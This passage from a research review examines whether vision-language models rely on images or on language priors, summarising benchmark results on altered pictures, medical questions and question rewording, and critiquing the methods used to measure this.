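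A fourth model, LLaVA-Med-7B, answered "yes" to every question. "Yes" was the correct answer to 59.7% of the questions about whether a finding was present, so that was the model's accuracy on them, and its balanced accuracy was 50%. In one part of the benchmark, every finding asked about was present, so always answering "yes" would score 100%. A text-only model scored 91.8% on that part, more than any multimodal model that used the images.

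### Changing the wording of the question

Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*, kept 540 pictures fixed and varied the questions. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro write four new questions for each picture. Three drew on the original question or on simpler questions about the picture's contents, and the fourth used the picture alone. All 11 models did worst on the fourth. Qwen3.5-9B fell from 69.3% on the original questions to 42.0%, and Phi-4 Multimodal fell from 49.8% to 10.0%.

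The researchers interpret this as reliance on textual clues, but the fourth version was probably just harder. In their own blind test, six open models answered only 5% to 9% of the original questions correctly without the picture, so the text alone offered few clues. Human reviewers also had to correct 42.8% of the answers that Gemini 2.5 Pro had supplied for the fourth version, against 12% to 22% for the other three. The low blind scores also show how much the answer format matters, since a model that has to produce its own answer can't reach 50% by guessing between two options.

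### When picture and expectation disagree

A model may use pictures on ordinary questions but still follow its prior when a picture contradicts it. In *Believing Is Seeing*, Vankadaru and DuTell (2026) studied such conflicts in 11 open models. In one picture, a pirate has an eagle on his shoulder where a model would expect a parrot. They counted a conflict only if the model gave the expected answer without the picture, so accuracy without pictures was zero by design. With the picture, the models preferred the correct answer in 64% to 82% of conflicts.

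The researchers then blurred the pictures or added noise, and fitted this formula to each model's choices:

log-odds of following the picture = a log τ − bπ + c

Here τ measures how clear the picture is, π measures how strongly the model favours the expected answer without seeing it, and a, b and c are fitted numbers. Both a and b were clearly positive in 10 of the 11 models. Clarity and expectation each shifted the log-odds by an amount that didn't depend on the other. Seven models tested at a fixed image size followed the picture 20 to 48 points less often under the strongest blur, whether their expectation was weak or strong.

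Bayes' rule implies that a model should rely more on expectation when a picture is blurred. It is harder to justify a model following expectation in 18% to 36% of conflicts when the picture is clear. The formula also explained only 3% to 10% of the variation between cases, so most of what decides a particular conflict remains unknown.

Greying out the object that contradicted the expectation weakened the models' preference for the correct answer, but greying out an equal area elsewhere had almost no effect. Three newer commercial models, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, also depended on this object. They kept the correct answer in 83% to 91% of cases when given only a crop of the object, compared with 30% to 51% when given a random crop of the same size.

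In the open models, the researchers found a small set of components that added the object's information to the answer. Strengthening these components corrected only 12% to 33% of the cases where the model had followed its expectation. This partly supports the final-layer account, because some of the evidence was present but had too little weight. In most cases, though, giving it more weight did not correct the answer.

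The empty-input correction has a counterpart for pictures, which takes the model's normal answer and subtracts part of the answer it gives without the picture. Shin (2026) tested it in *BTS* on yes-or-no questions about whether an object was in a picture. On the hardest set, it raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy from 83.58% to 84.50%. It did not reduce errors in long captions.

### Animals with an extra leg

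Pictures that break a familiar pattern make it easy to score whether a model answers from the image or from its priors. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025) added legs to animals, stripes to logos and rows to game boards, then asked five leading models of the time to count them. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (Sun, Tu and colleagues, 2026) used altered objects, clothing and brain scans. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) used 554 pairs of pictures that differed only in the number of some part, such as a rabbit's ears. The table shows accuracy in percent.

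| Study | Tested | Ordinary pictures | Altered pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vo and colleagues | Average of 5 models | 100 | 17.1 |
| Sun and colleagues | GPT-5 | 78.3 | 46.7 |
| Sun and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4 | 70.7 | 46.6 |
| Alzahrani and colleagues | Average of 16 models | 91.6 | 49.5 |
| Alzahrani and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9 | 47.5 |
| Alzahrani and colleagues | People | 98.9 | 97.5 |

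The three studies used different pictures, so the higher scores in 2026 don't prove that models improved. In the 2025 study, the models counted the legs correctly on 1.0% of three-legged birds and 2.5% of five-legged mammals. Sun and colleagues reminded the models of the usual pattern before each question, which probably lowered accuracy on the altered pictures.

Of the three, *CounterCount* provides the strongest evidence about priors. People looked at each picture for only a few seconds and still scored 97.5%, so the pictures were clear enough to count from. The models gave the usual count in 77% of their errors, whereas choosing randomly among the three wrong options would produce it about a third of the time. A model that always gave the usual count would score 100% on ordinary pictures and 0% on altered ones, an average of 50%. Claude Sonnet 5 averaged 72%, well above that but far below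 the human average of 98%.

The models gave the usual count more often when parts were missing than when parts were added. They did so in 64% to 67% of cases when a picture had fewer parts than usual, such as an animal with three legs instead of four, and in 22% to 36% of cases when it had more.

In most of these tests, the researchers turned off the models' reasoning before answering, but reasoning helped only a little where they allowed it. In four open models, it raised accuracy on altered pictures by an average of 3.8 points. Telling the models that some pictures were altered raised average accuracy across all 16 by 4.3 points, as did blurring everything except the parts to be counted. Alzahrani and colleagues also increased the models' attention to those parts. Even with the best of 12 settings chosen for each model, this raised accuracy by just 3.3 points, which only modestly supports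 their conclusion that the models have the evidence but underuse it.

Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *When Words Speak Louder Than Images* by asking models simpler questions about the same picture. In one photograph, women play soccer on a beach while men play volleyball, and some models complete the caption "Some women are playing" with "volleyball". In cases where Gemma 3 4B made this kind of mistake, it correctly answered 92.9% of questions like "Is soccer being played?" and 87.5% of questions like "Are the women playing soccer?", but only 16.1% of questions like "Are the women playing volleyball?".

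The researchers infer that the model recognises the right evidence but fails to reject the misleading alternative. But the correct answer was "yes" to every question of the first two kinds and "no" to every question of the third, so a model that always said "yes" would score 100%, 100% and 0%, not far from these results. Alzahrani and colleagues left out yes-or-no questions because vision-language models tend to answer "yes".

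### What happens as models grow

Larger models can gain both structure and priors, so there may be no single answer to which one they use. *MedQA-MM* gives accuracy percentages for Qwen3.5 models on the same medical picture questions, which allows a rough comparison within that family.

| Parameters | Answer options only | Options and question | Options, question and picture | Added by the picture |
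|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 25.1 | 37.3 | 40.5 | 3.2 |
| 4 billion | 27.6 | 47.6 | 53.4 | 5.8 |
| 9 billion | 29.4 | 50.7 | 58.3 | 7.6 |
| 27 billion | 31.4 | 56.6 | 68.0 | 11.4 |

Larger models were better at answering from text alone, but they also gained more from the picture. From the smallest model to the largest, accuracy without the picture rose by 19 points, and the gain from adding the picture grew by 8 points. Adding the picture reduced the smallest model's errors by 5% and the largest model's by 26%.

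*CounterCount* also found that in most model families, larger models did better on altered pictures and gave the usual count less often, although the reverse was true in the Gemma 3 family. Size is not the only influence. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 47.5% on altered pictures, while the open model Gemma-4-31B scored 64.6%. Guo and Yuan found that two models of equal size, trained separately from scratch, collapsed on almost entirely different pairs of label words.

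A decisive test would give the same tasks to models of increasing size, all trained on the same data in the same way. It would hold label frequencies fixed in both the prompt and the test, and include equal numbers of cases that fit the usual pattern and cases that break it. Each correct answer would be equally common in both halves, so that a model could not score well by always giving the usual answer or its opposite. If pretraining mainly supplies structure, the accuracy gap between the two halves should close as the models grow. If it mainly strengthens priors, the gap should stay or widen, and a growing share of the errors should match the expected answer. Repeating the test at one size with different training data would separate the effect of scale from the effect of the data.
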